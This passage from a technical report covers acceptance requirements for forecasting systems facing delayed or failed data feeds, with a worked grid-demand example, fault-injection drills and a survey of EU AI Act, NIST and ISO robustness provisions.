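A requirement should also limit the probability of an error larger than a stated size, because one very large error can cause a blackout or a missed flood warning while barely changing an annual average. The next table gives the probability of an error larger than two standard deviations of the series, assuming the noise is normally distributed.

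| Delay | Best forecaster | Delay-blind model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004% | 0.0004% |
| 3 hours | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 12 hours | 3.9% | 8.5% |
| All hours | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| Expected hours a year | 5.5 | 10.6 |

The delay-blind model has almost twice as many large misses. With fresh data, either model would have one about every 25 years, so a developer who tested only on fresh data would almost certainly see none.

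### Faults that come together or at the worst time

A backup feed protects a forecaster only against failures it doesn't share with the main feed. Suppose an operator has two feeds, each down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 50 minutes a year. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes by assuming that a fixed fraction of each unit's failures affects every unit at once. If that fraction is a tenth, both feeds are down for about 9.5 hours a year, 11 times as long.

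A third feed with the same shared cause would only reduce this to 8.8 hours. Without the shared cause, three feeds would all be down for about half a minute a year. An operator in this position would gain much more from a feed with a separate sensor, power supply and communications line than from another copy.

The operator also has to measure the error when both feeds are lost, because this error can be far larger than one would expect from the errors when each feed is lost alone. SensorFault-Bench can't provide this figure, because Windmann and colleagues leave combinations of faults to future work.

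Faults can also coincide with the hours when forecasts matter most. Suppose storms occupy 5% of hours, data are 12 hours late in 1% of all hours, and half of those delayed hours fall in storms. A supplier could truthfully promise that its data are less than 12 hours late 99% of the time, yet a flood forecaster would have stale readings in 10% of storm hours. Requirements should therefore set separate limits for high-stakes periods.

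### A sample acceptance requirement

The following requirement is for a grid operator that forecasts hourly demand from two feeds of meter readings. It turns the four conditions for graceful degradation into limits, and adds limits on clean error, large misses, bad months and storms. Errors are in units of the series' variance and misses in units of its standard deviation. The numbers suit the worked example, but a real operator would derive them from its own costs.

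| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Demand one hour ahead, with a 90% interval |
| Range of faults | Readings 0 to 12 hours late, at every whole hour, with both feeds late together |
| Clean error | At most 0.20 |
| Gradual loss | Excess loss rises by at most 0.05 for each extra hour of delay |
| Fallback | Error is never above that of the long-run average |
| Stated uncertainty | The 90% interval contains 87–93% of outcomes at each delay |
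| Large misses | Misses above 2 in at most 0.1% of all hours, and at most 5% of hours with a 12-hour delay |
| Bad months | Expected error above 0.25 in at most 5% of months |
| Storms | Misses above 2 in at most 0.5% of storm hours |
| Recovery | Error within 10% of the clean error two hours after timely readings return |
| Faults outside the range | A labelled fallback forecast, or an explicit error message if none is available |
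| Evidence | A paired test on a full year that the developer has not used, a replay of every outage in the last three years, and a planned fault injection each quarter |
| Review date | 1 December 2027, or earlier after retraining, a change of data supplier or a fault outside the range |

Suppose long delays come in 36-hour spells and affect 10% of storm hours, and storms are no harder to forecast than other weather. The best forecaster would then meet every limit. The delay-blind model would meet the limits on clean error, gradual loss and recovery, but fail the other five.

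The operator could still use the delay-blind model within a larger system. If software switched to the long-run average once the delay reached seven hours, the system would meet every limit except the one on stated uncertainty, because the model's intervals would still be too narrow at delays of one to six hours. Calibrating the intervals separately for each delay would correct this. The operator should therefore apply the requirement to the whole system, including its data checks and fallbacks, rather than to the model alone.

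### Adding recorded outages and fault injection

Simulated tests are better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out. Windmann and colleagues write that a model that degrades sharply is sensitive to the fault tested, but that low degradation is evidence of robustness only in the scenarios tested. They warn that their scores "cannot certify safety or determine operating limits", partly because the scores don't include an estimate of how often faults occur. They suggest field studies to check whether models rank in the same order under simulated faults as under recorded ones.

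The benchmark also leaves out closed-loop effects, in which the forecast influences the process being forecast. For example, a forecast of high demand may lead a grid operator to raise prices, which may reduce demand. An archive records only how customers responded to the forecasts issued at the time, so neither simulation nor replay can show what would have followed a different forecast.

Replaying recorded outages captures their real timing, including any link with storms and any tendency for feeds to fail together, but there are few outages to replay. In a typical year of the worked example, the delay-blind model would make seven or eight large misses during the 12-hour delays and the best forecaster would make three or four, all within two or three outages, so one year of service would not reliably show which was better.

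Planned fault injection provides more cases. The safest way to do it is to run a second copy of the system on live data, with its inputs delayed and nobody using its forecasts. The main copy keeps its normal inputs, so the operator can compare the two copies' forecasts under the same current conditions. Delaying the second copy's data by 12 hours for one week in each quarter would give 672 hours of results a year, nearly eight times as many as natural outages provide.

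A second copy can't test how people respond. For that, the operator has to inject a fault into the system that people use, which carries some risk. A cautious drill might go as follows:

1. Choose a quiet period and agree with users on a backup source of forecasts.
2. Set a limit on error or duration at which someone will restore the feed, and test the restoration procedure first.
3. Delay or block the feed before it reaches the data checks.
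4. Record how long the system takes to raise an alarm and switch, whether users notice the fallback label, and what they do.
5. Restore the feed and record how long the error takes to return to normal.

A drill like this might reveal that an alarm goes to someone who has left the company, or that a planning program discards the label. But drills in quiet periods can't reproduce the link between outages and storms, so the operator also needs the recorded outages.

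### Law and standards

The main official texts call for resilience in general terms, but none gives a measurable threshold for graceful degradation. They leave the limits to developers, operators or later standards.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, which would include faulty data feeds. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics they use, but the article does not specifically require a figure for accuracy during a fault, so reporting only the error on clean inputs might satisfy it. Systems that keep learning in service must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The article leaves measurement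 methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage.

The Act's recitals explain its aims. *Recital 75*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it meets certain anomalies or operates outside "predetermined boundaries". The range of faults in an acceptance requirement could serve as such a boundary, but under the recital the developer decides where to set it.

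As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates:

| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in service before the rules applied |

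Other high-risk systems already in service come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date.

Many forecasting models will fall outside Article 15. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the critical-infrastructure category as safety components whose failure could endanger life and health. The 2026 regulation narrows this to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes those meant only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience. A demand forecast used only to buy electricity cheaply would probably not qualify, but one intended to prevent dangerous grid failures might.

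Standards could eventually supply the missing measurements. A system that conforms to a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one such standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The planned robustness standard, EN 18229-5, is at an early stage, with a start date of 4 August 2026 in the German standards body DIN's entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a robustness guideline with sections on resistance to errors and on redundancy and backup plans.

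In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes resilient systems as able to keep working through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". The chapter recommends realistic test sets that represent expected conditions, and measurements that allow for some failures causing more harm than others. Both recommendations support weighting errors by frequency and harm. The chapter leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment. Under Govern 1.5, a provision in the framework's core, organisations should also decide how often to review their risk management.

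NIST is revising its AI Risk Management Framework and preparing a version for critical infrastructure. A concept note for that version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's needs. One of its examples is a system that degrades "gracefully and transparently" while alerting human supervisors. The note describes plans for measurable steps but contains no limits yet.

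The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers methods for testing neural networks. Part 1, which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted as *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), gives background on existing ways to assess robustness. Part 2, in CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods. These methods prove mathematically that a network has a stated property, but someone still has to choose the property and its limits.

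Such proofs work better for some input faults than others. The delay-blind model multiplies its latest reading by 0.9, so a sensor error of at most b can change its forecast by at most 0.9b. The effect of a 12-hour delay has no such limit unless there is a limit on how much demand can change in 12 hours. In the worked example, that change has a standard deviation of 1.2 and no maximum. Real demand has physical limits, but a guarantee based on the largest possible change would probably be too loose to help an operator decide whether to use the forecast.
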